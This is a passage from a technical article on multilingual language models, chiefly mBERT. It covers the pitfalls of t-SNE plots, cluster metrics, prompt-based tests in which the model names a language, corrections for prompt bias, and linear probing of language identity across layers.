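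The perplexity setting can also create or destroy groups in the plot. "How to Use t-SNE Effectively" plots 500 random points from a single cloud in 100 dimensions, and at a perplexity of 2 they form clumps. Too high a perplexity is a problem for languages with few vectors, such as Korean, which has 42 translation prompts. At a perplexity of 50, t-SNE would spread each Korean vector's neighbour probability over the equivalent of 50 neighbours. Only 41 other vectors are Korean, so some of that probability would have to go to other languages, however tight the Korean cluster was.

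The random start can also change the layout. For a knotted loop of points, five runs at a perplexity of 2 gave several different layouts, three of them with breaks that the loop doesn't have. Five runs at a perplexity of 50 gave the same layout apart from rotation and reflection. A single plot doesn't show whether another run would give the same layout.

Two separately fitted t-SNE plots can't be compared point by point. In *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024) stress that t-SNE has no fixed rule for turning a vector into a position. Each position depends on all the other vectors in the run. Gonen and colleagues draw one plot for mBERT's embeddings and another for its last layer. If a dot is at the top left of the first plot and the bottom right of the second, the difference isn't necessarily meaningful. Comparing the layers requires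 a score computed from the vectors.

### Does t-SNE exaggerate clusters?

A t-SNE plot can make clusters look more separated than they are. In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) prove that for any dataset with well-separated clusters, there are "impostor" datasets with arbitrarily weak separation and exactly the same possible t-SNE plots.

This is because adding the same amount to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction in the first formula by the same factor, which cancels. In the worked example, adding 100 turns the squared distances 1, 4 and 9 into 101, 104 and 109. The distances become 10.05, 10.20 and 10.44, so the Spanish vector is only 4% further away than the nearest French one, but the probabilities are still 0.728, 0.236 and 0.036.

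Something similar could happen with a language model. Suppose every token's vector contained a large component specific to that token and unrelated to all the others. These components would add about the same amount to every squared distance, and t-SNE would cancel most of it. A small component shared by all French vectors could then produce a clean French cluster. Bergam and colleagues note that this cancelling may help to filter out noise, so it is useful for detecting whether language groups exist at all, but it is a serious problem for testing whether language *dominates* the vectors, as "rather than semantics" suggests.

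To measure the strength of clusters they use the silhouette score. For each point, a is the average distance to the other members of its own cluster and b is the average distance to the nearest other cluster:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The average score over all points lies between −1 and 1. In the earlier example of *nose* and *milk* in French and Spanish, where the language axis was five times as long as the meaning axis, a is 2 and b is 10.1 for the language groups, which gives a score of 0.80. Grouping the four vectors by meaning instead gives −0.39. Adding 1,000 to every squared distance lowers the language score to 0.05 but does not change t-SNE's solutions.

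Bergam and colleagues built such an impostor for real measurements of 2,638 cells, and its plot was hard to tell from the original's. They also took 200 points that were all equally far apart and changed the distances by at most about 1%. Different changes produced completely different plots. This matters because distances in high-dimensional data are often nearly equal.

t-SNE can also hide clusters that exist in the data. The same team sampled 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions, which t-SNE separated correctly, and then added one more point at the overall average. That point became the nearest neighbour of most of the others, and the two clusters disappeared from the plot. They also tested 2,225 BBC news articles, turned into vectors by RoBERTa, an English relative of BERT, and had to add 220 such points to halve the silhouette score of the five topics in the plot.

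These are worst cases, built by people who knew the weakness, and they don't show that published language plots are wrong. But Liu and colleagues find a milder exaggeration in data that wasn't designed to mislead. They sampled 500 points from two overlapping groups, and t-SNE pushed the points in the overlap towards one side or the other, which made the groups look more distinct than they were. Similarly, a sentence half in Hindi and half in English might appear inside one language's cluster even when its vector lies between the two. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case in genetics, where a child with parents from different continents may appear inside one population's cluster.

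A better algorithm would not remove the difficulty altogether. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, treat a dataset as a network that links each point to its neighbours. For nearly all such networks, the number of dimensions needed to keep neighbours close and other points apart grows with the logarithm of the number of points, so two or three dimensions are too few for a large enough dataset. This typically holds even when the data have clear clusters. But the result is about typical random networks, and the neighbours of language vectors are hardly random, so it can't show how many errors a particular plot contains.

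### PCA, UMAP and linear discriminant analysis

Principal component analysis, or PCA, is the oldest of the common alternatives. It finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. A plot shows the first two directions. Because PCA is a fixed linear projection, anyone can add new vectors to the plot later, and readers can tell from each axis's share of the variance how much of the variation the plot shows. In the four-word example, the language axis has 96% of the variance, so a PCA plot would clearly separate the two languages.

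De Bodt and colleagues applied six dimensionality-reduction methods to 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, each represented by 768 numbers from a language model. The first two principal components captured 6.6% of the variance, and their plot showed no clear clusters, while t-SNE and UMAP showed separate clusters for topics such as video games and mathematics. A PCA plot of multilingual text could likewise fail to separate languages, because the average vectors of 33 languages can differ along as many as 32 directions and the plot shows only two.

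UMAP is a method related to t-SNE. It pulls neighbours together more strongly, so its clusters look tighter, but the extra tightness is not evidence about the data. Bergam and colleagues found that UMAP also plotted their impostor dataset much like the original, although adding a single point disrupted the plot less than with t-SNE.

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), by contrast, uses the language labels to find axes along which the languages' averages are far apart and each language's vectors are close together. This makes it a sensible way to show how languages differ, but a plot of the same vectors that determined the axes is weak evidence that they do. If 700 random vectors of 768 numbers each are labeled by coin toss, some axis will almost always separate the two "languages" perfectly. Finding the axes with one set of texts and plotting another avoids this problem. The risk also shrinks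 as the number of vectors grows. *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2022) used 4,000 vectors for each of 88 languages to compute such axes for XLM-R.

| Method | Uses language labels | What it tries to preserve or show | Fixed rule for new vectors | Main risk in a language plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | no | directions of greatest variance | yes | languages differ along axes outside the plot |
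| t-SNE | no | close neighbours | no | weak groups look strong; gaps and sizes mislead |
| UMAP | no | close neighbours, with stronger attraction | no | as for t-SNE, with even tighter clusters |
| LDA | yes | separation between languages | yes | separates chance differences unless tested on held-out texts |

### Checks to run alongside a plot

The easiest check is to repeat the plot with several perplexities and several random starts. Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2025), in *High-Dimensional Interlingual Representations of Large Language Models*, varied the perplexity for Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual generative model. They plotted vectors for the same sentences in 31 languages from layers 0, 16 and 32, at perplexities of 5, 15, 30 and 50. The trends were consistent across perplexities. In layers 0 and 32, the sentences grouped by linguistic features and by how much text is available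 in a language, with little overlap. In layer 16, several languages overlapped, such as Chinese with French.

The range suits their data quite well. Each sentence has 30 translations, which would be its 30 nearest neighbours in a layer that did not encode which language a sentence is in. But each language has 997 sentences, so even a perplexity of 50 covers only about a twentieth of one language. Agreement between the four settings supports what the plots show about neighbours, but it is only weak evidence for the distances between language groups.

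t-SNE can easily put unrelated points side by side, so Wilie and colleagues go too far when they also reason that an overlap on the plane implies closeness in the original space. But they also compute two scores from each sentence's nearest neighbours, using the full vectors. The "bridge" score is the share of a language's sentences whose neighbours include sentences from at least a set number of other languages. "Reachability" is the share of all other languages that appear among the neighbours of at least one of the language's sentences. The bridge score is more informative, because a single stray neighbour is enough to count a language as reached.

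A simpler version is the share of nearest neighbours in the same language:

same-language share = average over all vectors of (number of the k nearest neighbours in the vector's own language) / k

This check is the closest to what t-SNE tries to preserve. Its result needs to be compared with chance, which depends on how many vectors each language has. With 33 languages and 100 vectors each, random neighbours would match 3% of the time. Translations can also fill the top places and hide a preference for the same language among the other results. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *LANGSAE EDITING*, where they tested document search over ten equally represented languages. For Chinese queries, they took the top 20 results and removed the correct answers in every language. Of the 17.4 results left on average, 17.0 were in Chinese.

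A cluster score such as V-measure should also accompany the plot, computed from the original vectors, as the 80.5% for the TED words was. De Bodt and colleagues advise against running any further analysis on the two-dimensional coordinates, because the plot's distortions would affect the results.

But V-measure and the neighbour share, like t-SNE, don't show how strongly the vectors cluster by language. Adding a constant to all squared distances changes neither the order of the neighbours nor the best K-means clustering, because the total that K-means minimises rises by the same amount for every division of the vectors into K groups. So a V-measure of 80.5% means that the groups match the languages well, but vectors in different groups could still be only slightly further apart than vectors in the same group. The silhouette score would detect this, but few of the mBERT studies discussed so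 far report it.

Finally, the dots can be recoloured by meaning, so that translations of the same sentence share a colour. This doesn't require running t-SNE again, because the positions stay the same. It works best with a small number of translated sentences, since readers can't tell 997 colours apart. If there are no translations, the dots could be coloured by topic or sentence length instead.

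### Language without visible clusters

A t-SNE plot in which languages are thoroughly mixed is even harder to interpret than one with well-separated clusters. The clearest example is in *On the Language-specificity of Multilingual BERT and the Impact of Fine-tuning*, where a plot of Wikipedia paragraphs in 33 languages, encoded with the original mBERT, shows almost no visible language clusters. t-SNE didn't cause the mixing, because K-means on the full vectors also separated the languages poorly. The paper reports an average V-measure of only 11.7% over ten runs on 3,300 paragraphs, 100 per language.

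But a single-layer classifier, trained on labelled paragraphs and tested on new ones, identified the languages with a macro F1 of 97.0%. F1 combines the share of a language's texts that the classifier finds with the share of its guesses for that language that are right, and macro F1 averages this over all languages. The paper concludes that the vectors are linearly separable by language but not clustered by it.

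Both can be true because K-means and t-SNE depend on overall distances, whereas a linear classifier can put most of its weight on a few directions that differ between languages. If the language axis in the *nose* and *milk* example is much shorter than the meaning axis, the plot and the clusters group points by meaning, but the sign of the language coordinate still identifies the language every time. In mBERT's paragraph vectors, the larger differences might come from topic, length or something else, and neither the V-measure nor the F1 score shows which.

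## Can mBERT name a language when the language's name is masked?

Clusters in mBERT's vectors don't show whether the language affects its predictions, so Gonen and colleagues checked by reversing their translation test. They gave mBERT an English word and its translation and had it predict the name of the translation's language. They expected it to succeed because its vectors at the mask had clustered by target language.

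### One item, from prompt to rank

For *nose* and its French translation *nez*, the prompt is

The word 'nose' in ___ is: nez.

with the mask token in the gap. Suppose the highest scores in the vocabulary are 9.0 for *English*, 8.0 for *question* ("the word in question" is a common phrase), 7.5 for *French* and 6.0 for *German*. *French* comes third, so the item counts as wrong at k = 1 and right at k = 5 and k = 10. If only names of languages are candidates, *question* drops out and *French* comes second. Without *English* it comes first, and the same scores now count as a success at k = 1.

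Gonen and colleagues ran this test on 47 languages, which are all the NorthEuraLex languages other than English whose English names are single tokens. The translations can be longer, since mBERT only reads them, and the results suggest that the team included multi-token words. Farsi has an accuracy@5 of 0.001, which requires at least 667 items, because one correct answer out of fewer would round to 0.002 or more. No language had more than 452 items in the translation test.

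| Language | Script | Accuracy@1 | Accuracy@5 | Accuracy@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | Greek | 0.986 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Russian | Cyrillic | 0.943 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| German | Latin | 0.758 | 0.951 | 0.991 |
| Latin | Latin | 0.626 | 0.900 | 0.959 |
| Dutch | Latin | 0.315 | 0.846 | 0.965 |
| Ukrainian | Cyrillic | 0.147 | 0.831 | 0.894 |
| Romanian | Latin | 0.069 | 0.110 | 0.164 |
| Bulgarian | Cyrillic | 0.040 | 0.582 | 0.815 |
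| Georgian | Georgian | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.183 |
| Farsi | Arabic | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.013 |
| **Median of all 47** | | **0.170** | **0.548** | **0.709** |

The paper's main table lists only the 20 languages on which mBERT does best, with a median accuracy@1 of 0.574. The other 27 are in an appendix, and the median across all 47 is 0.170. mBERT ranks the right name first more than half the time for only twelve languages.

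Two of the 47 languages, Ket (spoken in Siberia) and Lak (spoken in the Caucasus), should probably be excluded because they are not among mBERT's training languages. Both score zero at every k. The tokens *ket* and *lak* are probably in the vocabulary because other languages contain those letter sequences (*lak* is Dutch for varnish). Without these two languages, the median accuracy@1 would be 0.180.

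### What changes with k

The value of k hardly matters for Greek, but the score for Ukrainian rises from 0.147 at k = 1 to 0.831 at k = 5, and the score for Bulgarian rises from 0.040 to 0.582. Hindi rises from 0.037 at k = 1 to 0.467 at k = 5 and 0.775 at k = 10. For these three languages, mBERT usually ranks the right name near the top but not first.

mBERT probably recognises the Cyrillic letters in Ukrainian and Bulgarian text and ranks *Russian* first because Russian is the most common language written in them. Its average accuracy@1 for Russian, Ukrainian and Bulgarian is 0.377, only slightly better than the 0.333 it would get by always answering *Russian*. This explanation is an inference, because Gonen and colleagues do not report which names ranked first for Ukrainian and Bulgarian.

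The same comparison is possible for the whole test. The 47 languages use 15 scripts. A program that could recognise only the script, and had one fixed answer for each, would have an average accuracy@1 of 15/47, or 0.32. mBERT's average is 0.28. But it gets there in a very different way:

| Languages | Number | Script-only program | mBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin alphabet | 27 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Other scripts | 20 | 0.70 | 0.29 |

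mBERT does about seven times as well as the program on languages in the Latin alphabet, where the script is no help, so it must be getting something from the words themselves. On the other languages, it does much worse than the program, which needs only to look at the letters. Gonen and colleagues observe that the languages mBERT names most accurately are either widely spoken or have their own script. But having its own script isn't enough for a language to score well, since Georgian and Armenian each have one, as Greek does, and they score 0.000 and 0.060.

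mBERT can very likely tell Georgian text from Russian, since the two share no letters. Its vectors probably encode the language even when it fails to predict the token *Georgian*, so a low score in this test is poor evidence that the information is missing.

Current generative models show a similar gap between naming a language and using text in it. *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (2026) tests models on a language's grammar after showing them sentences with translations. One model, Luna, could name the language in 80% of cases. Another, Gemma 4, gained more from 128 sentence pairs, compared with having only the language's name, on languages it couldn't identify from 16 pairs (7.1 points) than on those it could identify (5.3 points).

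### Confusions and training data

Gonen and colleagues also made a confusion matrix for the 20 best languages, which shows how often mBERT answers with each name for each true language. Most confusions are within a family:

- Germanic: German, Dutch, Swedish and Danish
- Romance: French, Latin, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese
- Semitic: Arabic and Hebrew

mBERT also sometimes confuses the Germanic and Romance languages, and it predicts *German* and *French* too often. The team plotted the square roots of the values to make small ones visible, which makes the errors look larger than they are. A confusion that affects 4% of items appears as 0.2, while a language that mBERT gets right 64% of the time appears as 0.8. They also left out *English*, which mBERT predicted often, probably because the template is in English.

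Many Spanish and Portuguese words look alike, which is enough to explain why mBERT confuses the two languages. Shared spellings can't explain why it confuses Arabic with Hebrew, because they have different alphabets. mBERT may represent these two languages similarly, or it may have similar output embeddings for the names *Arabic* and *Hebrew*, which occur in similar English sentences. The matrix can't distinguish between these explanations.

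Across all 47 languages, accuracy@1 has a rank correlation of 0.53 with the number of Wikipedia articles in the language. Rank correlation depends only on the order of the languages on each measure, so mBERT's resampling of its training data, which preserves that order, doesn't affect it. With so few languages the estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.28 to 0.71. The article counts are from May 2020, well after mBERT's release, and are only a loose measure of how much real text a language has. Kassner, Dufter and Schütze (2021) point out in *Multilingual LAMA* that the Cebuano Wikipedia consists mostly of machine-translated articles.

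A bigger problem is that languages with large Wikipedias also tend to have names that are common in English text. The correlation could mean that mBERT has learned these languages better, or only that it predicts their names more readily. The result for Latin suggests that the name matters. Latin scores 0.626, against 0.147 for Ukrainian and 0.080 for Czech, even though its Wikipedia is much smaller than theirs. Its name is common in English text, which often explains what a word means "in Latin".

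### Does mBERT just answer with common names?

Research on factual knowledge gives good reason to suspect this. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) masked the subject in prompts such as "Steve Jobs was born in ___" and compared the larger English BERT's predictions with and without the subject. In more than half of the relations, the two sets of predictions had a correlation above 0.6. They also built a test in which every answer was equally common. The five most frequent correct answers to each relation covered only 7.8% of the items on average, but BERT's five most frequent predictions covered 52%.

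A model that favours certain answers can get an inflated score if those answers are often correct in the test. Keleg and Magdy (2023) found in *DLAMA* that *French* was the correct answer to 60% of the questions about people's native languages in Kassner and colleagues' benchmark, so a model that always answered *French* would score 60% on them. The test by Gonen and colleagues doesn't have this weakness, because NorthEuraLex has roughly the same number of words for every language. Answering *French* every time would give an average accuracy@1 of 1/47, or about 0.02, far below mBERT's 0.28.

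Accuracy@1 for an individual language counts only items in that language, so the German score ignores how often mBERT answers *German* when the language is something else. A model that always answered *French* would score perfectly on French and zero on every other language. With 1,000 words per language, mBERT would be right on 758 German items. If it also answered *German* for 2% of the 46,000 items in other languages, it would add 920 wrong answers, so most of its *German* answers would be wrong. Reporting either the share of each answer that is correct or an F1 score would show this.

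It is also unclear how much *English* lowers the scores, because Gonen and colleagues say only that they removed it from the confusion matrix. If it was still a candidate in the accuracy scores, removing it would move some of the correct names up one place. The new accuracy@1 would then lie between the old accuracy@1 and the old accuracy@5. For Dutch, that range is 0.315 to 0.846, so accuracy could be much higher without *English*. For Romanian, it is only 0.069 to 0.110, so *English* can't be the main reason for the failure.

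### Which names count as right?

Farsi's score may depend on which name counts as correct. The test accepts only *farsi*, so it would mark *Persian* wrong. English Wikipedia calls the language *Persian*, so *Farsi* is probably the rarer name in mBERT's training text.

Keleg and Magdy found, for example, that mBERT got 1.5% of questions about religion right in English and 54.6% in Russian. The English template was "[X] is affiliated with the [Y] religion", which calls for *Christian* or *Muslim*, but the answer key almost always had *Christianity* or *Islam*. They solved this by treating both forms as the same answer. The equivalent for languages would be to add the probabilities of *Farsi* and *Persian* before ranking.

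Some items also have several right answers. The predictions that Gonen and colleagues print for another experiment are in lower case and have lost their accents, such as *zacatku* for the Czech *začátku*. This suggests that they used the uncased release of mBERT, which covers 102 languages according to Hugging Face's *bert-base-multilingual-uncased* page. In that release, the words for *hand* in German (*Hand*), Dutch (*hand*), Swedish (*hand*), Danish (*hånd*) and Norwegian (*hånd*) all become *hand*. The prompt for all five languages is then

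The word 'hand' in ___ is: hand.

Identical prompts produce identical rankings, so mBERT can be right for at most one of the five at k = 1, but for all of them at k = 10. Even a model with perfect knowledge of every language would therefore score higher as k grows, which may explain part of Dutch's rise from 0.315 to 0.965. Losing accents would also remove useful clues in languages such as Czech, Romanian and Latvian, which all score badly.

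A fairer rule would accept any language in which the word has that spelling. Keleg and Magdy do something similar when a factual question has more than one correct answer.

### Names of several tokens

Restricting the test to single-token names excludes 59 of the 107 languages in NorthEuraLex. Chinese is missing, for example, presumably because its label in the database is longer than one token. The vocabulary mostly reserves single tokens for frequent words, so the missing names are probably rarer than the 47 in the test. If mBERT does favour common names, it would do worse on the missing ones, and the median of 0.170 would overstate its performance across all the languages.

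Longer names need several masks. Kassner and colleagues put in one mask for each of the l tokens of an answer and average the log probabilities:

score(name) = (1/l) × Σ log P(token i at mask i)

They then compare candidates of different lengths by this average score. Averaging keeps long names from losing merely because they have more tokens, but it can favor them too much. A two-token name with log probabilities of −6 and −0.2 scores −3.1 and beats a single-token name at −3.5, even though its total log probability of −6.2 makes it much less likely. *X-FACTR* (2020) develops several other ways of choosing answers of more than one token.

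### The whole vocabulary or a list of names?

The meaning of the scores depends greatly on whether mBERT had to choose from its whole vocabulary or only from names of languages. Gonen, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) do not say which in the paper. The README they published with their code points to a notebook for this experiment but does not describe the candidates either. The whole vocabulary is more likely, because the translation test ranked the whole vocabulary and this test reuses its template.

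Some of mBERT's errors may come from predicting the wrong kind of word rather than the wrong language. Kassner and colleagues found that for "[X] was born in ___", mBERT predicted years where the English BERT predicted cities. mBERT could also predict a year or a place after "The word 'nose' in". They avoided the problem by ranking only the possible answers to each question, which raised average accuracy@1 from 0.03 to 0.17 for answers of several tokens.

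A list makes success by luck more common, though. If mBERT ranked only the 48 names, counting *English*, eight of the 47 languages score below chance at k = 10, including Romanian at 0.164. If it ranked the whole vocabulary, 0.164 is well over a thousand times better than chance. Publishing both rankings would show separately whether mBERT predicts a language name in the gap and whether it predicts the right one.

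### Removing the words

The most direct control is to take the words out of the prompt and see which names mBERT still predicts. Cao and colleagues do this with masks. There are several useful versions for the language test, none of which Gonen and colleagues report. In each, only the prediction in the gap after "in" counts:

| Prompt | What it would test |
|---|---|
| The word '___' in ___ is: ___. | which names the template favours on its own |
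| The word 'nose' in ___ is: ___. | whether the English word changes this |
| The word '___' in ___ is: nez. | whether the foreign word is enough to identify the language |
| The word 'nose' in ___ is: lait. | whether the two words have to be translations |

If mBERT does as well with *nez* alone as with both "nose" and *nez*, the test measures only how well it identifies the language of a word. If accuracy falls sharply when *nez* is replaced with a French word that doesn't mean "nose", such as *lait* ("milk"), mBERT is also using the words' meanings.

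The result of the first prompt can be turned into a single number. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) uses

bias level = 1 − H / H(max)

where H is the entropy of the probabilities over the candidates and H(max) is its value when they are all equal. The result is 0 if the template favours no name and 1 if it always gives the same one. If *English* had half the probability and 47 other names shared the rest equally, the bias level would be 0.32.

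No way of removing a word is perfectly neutral. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!*, list a mask, "N/A" and an empty string as options. They used a mask but acknowledged that it may not give the best estimate of the bias. This matters for the language test because a prompt with three masks is very unlike normal text.

### Correcting for favourite names

Once the template's own preferences are known, they can be divided out. Here is an invented example with the word for *bread* in Ukrainian (*хліб*) and Russian (*хлеб*):

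| Name | Probability without the words | With *хліб* | Ratio | With *хлеб* | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Russian* | 0.10 | 0.60 | 6 | 0.80 | 8 |
| *Ukrainian* | 0.01 | 0.20 | **20** | 0.05 | 5 |

Without a correction, mBERT predicts *Russian* both times. Dividing by the first column makes both predictions correct. The same result on real data would confirm that mBERT can distinguish Ukrainian from Russian and is merely biased toward the more common name.

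But if *Ukrainian* had a probability of 0.12 with *хлеб*, its ratio would be 12, and the correction would replace the right answer, Russian, with a wrong one. A rise in Ukrainian's score is therefore weak evidence that the correction helps, since Russian's score may have fallen as a result. The average over all the languages has to rise as well. Very rare names are also a risk, because dividing by a tiny probability can turn noise into a large ratio.

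Xu and colleagues make the correction in the vectors instead. They take h, the final-layer vector at the mask, and subtract h₀, the vector at the same mask when the subject is missing. They present this as an alternative to adjusting the probabilities, but the two are almost the same. With the formula for mBERT's predictions, the logarithm of the ratio in the table is

log P(w | full prompt) − log P(w | template only) = e(w) · (h − h₀) + constant

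The constant is the same for every name, so the ranking depends only on the product of the output embedding and the subtracted vector. Xu and colleagues compute the same product, so their ranking can differ only through the bias b(w), which cancels in the ratio but may remain in their version.

In their results, the effect of the correction depended on the mix of answers in the test. With the handwritten templates, the correction lowered the English BERT's accuracy from 37.1% to 32.4% on a benchmark where some answers are much more common than others, but raised it from 20.0% to 24.2% on one where all answers are equally common. The answers in the language test are also equally common, so a correction should, if anything, help mBERT.

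Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2023), in *Unleashing the Multilingual Encoder Potential*, tried such corrections on mBERT. They had it classify texts by filling a gap with a word such as *good* or *bad*. Its average score over four tasks was 30.2 without a correction, 37.3 after dividing by the probabilities for an empty template, and 40.8, the best result, after dividing by each label's average probability over the whole test set. A correction can only uncover information that a preference was hiding, so it doesn't always help. On XNLI, dividing by the template's probabilities left the score at 33.6, about what guessing among three labels would give.

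These tasks have at most five labels, and the gains may not carry over to 47 language names. Dividing by the test-set average also makes every result depend on which languages the test set includes.

### Trying other templates

Gonen and colleagues chose their template because it was the best of seven for translation, and they report the language test only for that template. It may not be the best one for naming languages. A template like "'nez' is the ___ word for 'nose'" is harder to fill with a year or a place.

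The effect of a template's wording varies widely. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) concludes that predictions of facts are highly sensitive to the template. In *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, the answer *science* had an average probability of 8.3% across all templates for one relation, but 52.8% with the template "[Y] contains [X] as one of its elements." Keleg and Magdy cite earlier results in which mBERT and XLM-R gave less consistent answers to paraphrases than the English BERT. But when native speakers corrected and reworded Kassner and colleagues' machine-translated templates, accuracy rose only from 18.1% to 20.9% in German and from 0.4% to 0.7% in Japanese.

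The simplest precaution is to run several templates and report the range of results. Averaging the templates' probabilities before ranking the language names would also reduce the effect of any single template's bias toward particular names. Researchers who want to use only the best template should select it on one set of words and test it on another.

Translating the template would test the idea that mBERT overpredicts *English* because the prompt is in English. Kassner and colleagues saw a similar effect with "[X] was created in ___". The most frequent answer was Germany in German, Italy in Italian and the Netherlands in Dutch, though in English it was Japan. If mBERT overpredicted *français* in a French version of the language prompt, that would support the explanation. If it still predicted *anglais* most often, the English source word might be responsible.

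Ordinary sentences can also serve as prompts. *Comparing Template-based and Template-free Language Model Probing* (2024) compares templates with prompts that are different for almost every item. It finds that without a template, accuracy@1 can be up to 42% lower and models repeat similar answers less often. To test language names this way, one could mask the name in sentences that explain where a word comes from. The sentences would have to be newer than mBERT's training text, because that text comes from Wikipedia, which is full of such sentences, and mBERT may have seen the answers.

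## Can a classifier read the language at every layer?

mBERT can fail to name a language, as it does with Georgian, even when its vectors probably encode which language it is reading. A more direct test is to train a small program to read the language from the vectors. Researchers call such a program a probing classifier, or probe.

To build one, a researcher runs mBERT on sentences whose language is known and saves the vectors from one layer. mBERT is frozen, meaning that its parameters stay fixed and only the probe learns. The usual probe is a single linear layer:

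P(language) = softmax(W · h + c)

W has one row of 768 numbers for each language. The probe scores a language by taking the dot product of that language's row with the vector h and adding a constant. For 73 languages, this makes 73 × 769 = 56,137 parameters, far fewer than mBERT's 179 million. The boundary between any two languages is flat, like a plane in ordinary space. The researcher then tests the probe on sentences held out of training and repeats the procedure for other layers.

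### The results

Wu and Dredze tested this with WiLI-2018, a collection of Wikipedia paragraphs, keeping the 99 languages that mBERT also covers. They took the first two sentences of each paragraph and pooled their token vectors without regard to word order. Accuracy was about 96% at every layer they tested, including "layer 0", the embeddings that enter the first of the twelve layers. Guessing would give 1%.

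Libovický and colleagues trained on much more text: 100,000 Wikipedia sentences for each of the 73 languages that mBERT and XLM-R share, with another 5,000 per language for testing. They also retrained two ordinary language-identification programs, fastText and langid.py, on the same data. For the neural models, these are the results from the best layer:

| System | What the classifier reads | Accuracy |
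|---|---|---|
| mBERT | average of the token vectors | 0.960 |
| mBERT | vector of the front marker | 0.935 |
| Six-layer model trained to imitate mBERT | average of the token vectors | 0.953 |
| XLM-R | average of the token vectors | 0.950 |
| fastText | the text itself | 0.918 |
| langid.py | the text itself | 0.901 |

A probe on mBERT's sentence averages makes about half as many errors as fastText. mBERT may have an advantage because its training data came from Wikipedia and could have included the test sentences (without language labels). But XLM-R was trained on web text and also beats fastText, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Some errors may be unavoidable, since the test includes sentences as short as 20 characters, which may contain little more than a name.

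### Why accuracy can stay flat while the clusters change

A linear classifier can separate languages that barely form clusters, as with the Wikipedia paragraphs in 33 languages. The language can therefore be equally readable at every layer even if the language clusters are clearer in some layers than in others.

Suppose the vectors of two languages are equally scattered in 768 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 along each axis, and that the two language means are a distance D apart. Two vectors from the same language have an average squared distance of 2 × 768 = 1,536. For two vectors from different languages, it is 1,536 + D². A plane halfway between the means puts a vector on the correct side with probability Φ(D/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The distances below are square roots of the average squared distances:

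| D | Distance within a language | Distance between languages | Accuracy of the plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 84.1% |
| 6 | 39.2 | 39.6 | 99.9% |
| 60 | 39.2 | 71.7 | 100% |

At D = 6, vectors from different languages are only 1% further apart than vectors from the same language, so K-means would struggle to separate the languages. The linear classifier is already almost perfect, because it can ignore the 767 directions in which the languages don't differ. Making D ten times larger creates obvious clusters but adds only a tenth of a percentage point to the classifier's accuracy. Accuracy can therefore stay nearly constant, close to 100%, while the geometry changes a lot.

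The same contrast appears in real models. Lopo, Habibi and colleagues (2025), in *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models*, compared a linear probe with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a vector by the languages of the labelled vectors closest to it. They tested LaBSE, an encoder trained to give translations similar final vectors, and Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small generative model. These are their F1 scores on FLORES-200, a set of translated sentences:

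| Model and layer | Linear probe | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| LaBSE, first | 95.1 | 88.4 |
| LaBSE, middle | 94.2 | 78.9 |
| LaBSE, last | 70.9 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, first | 94.2 | 83.7 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, middle | 91.8 | 55.3 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, last | 92.5 | 71.7 |

Between the first and middle layers of Qwen, the linear score falls by about 2 points and the nearest-neighbour score by 28. In LaBSE's last layer, a vector's language is almost impossible to identify from its neighbours, yet a linear probe still scores 70.9. On another dataset, NusaX, the nearest-neighbour score for that layer is 0, which is worse than guessing, probably because a sentence's nearest neighbours there are its translations into other languages.

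### Are the early or the late layers more language-specific?

Since probe accuracy hardly varies in mBERT, researchers have used other measures to compare its layers, and these disagree.

Pires and colleagues used the vectors from each layer to match 5,000 sentences with their translations. For English and German, for example, they added the average difference between the two languages' vectors to each English vector and looked for the nearest German sentence. This was the correct translation more than half the time in all but the bottom layers, though accuracy fell in the last few. They suspect that the bottom layers hold more information about individual tokens, which differ between languages, and suggest that the last layers need language-specific information to predict words. If both are right, the middle layers would be the least language-specific. Libovický and colleagues' sentence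 search worked best in the eighth layer, which is consistent with this explanation.

But adding the average difference removes any offset that all German sentences share, so such an offset can't explain the fall in the last layers, although a probe could use it to identify German. The fall must come from differences that vary from sentence to sentence, or from a weaker encoding of meaning.

Singh, McCann and colleagues reach a different conclusion in *BERT is Not an Interlingua and the Bias of Tokenization*. They found that mBERT keeps its languages apart instead of using a common space, and that the separation grows with depth. They used canonical correlation analysis, which looks for directions in two sets of vectors along which the values rise and fall together. Correlation ignores constant offsets, which a linear probe can use, so this result, too, does not measure what a probe could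 detect.

*Similarity of Sentence Representations in Multilingual LMs* (2021) tries to resolve the conflict. It contrasts Singh and colleagues' result with later work in which the early layers are less aligned than the middle ones, and shows that the similarity between languages in mBERT can appear to fall or rise with depth. *Cross-lingual Similarity of Multilingual Representations Revisited* (2022) gives a reason to distrust at least one popular measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how a set of sentences is arranged in one language with how their translations are arranged in another. For the vectors of the front marker, CKA detected the similarity between languages in the last layer but missed it in layers 6 to 11. A simpler measure, which correlates each number in a sentence's vector with the number in the same position in its translation's vector, detected the similarity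 in every layer.

The direct translation searches are easier to interpret because each match is either right or wrong. They suggest that mBERT represents translations most similarly in its middle layers. None of these results conflicts with the flat probe accuracy, since a classifier can still identify the language as translations move closer together or further apart.

### What does high accuracy prove?

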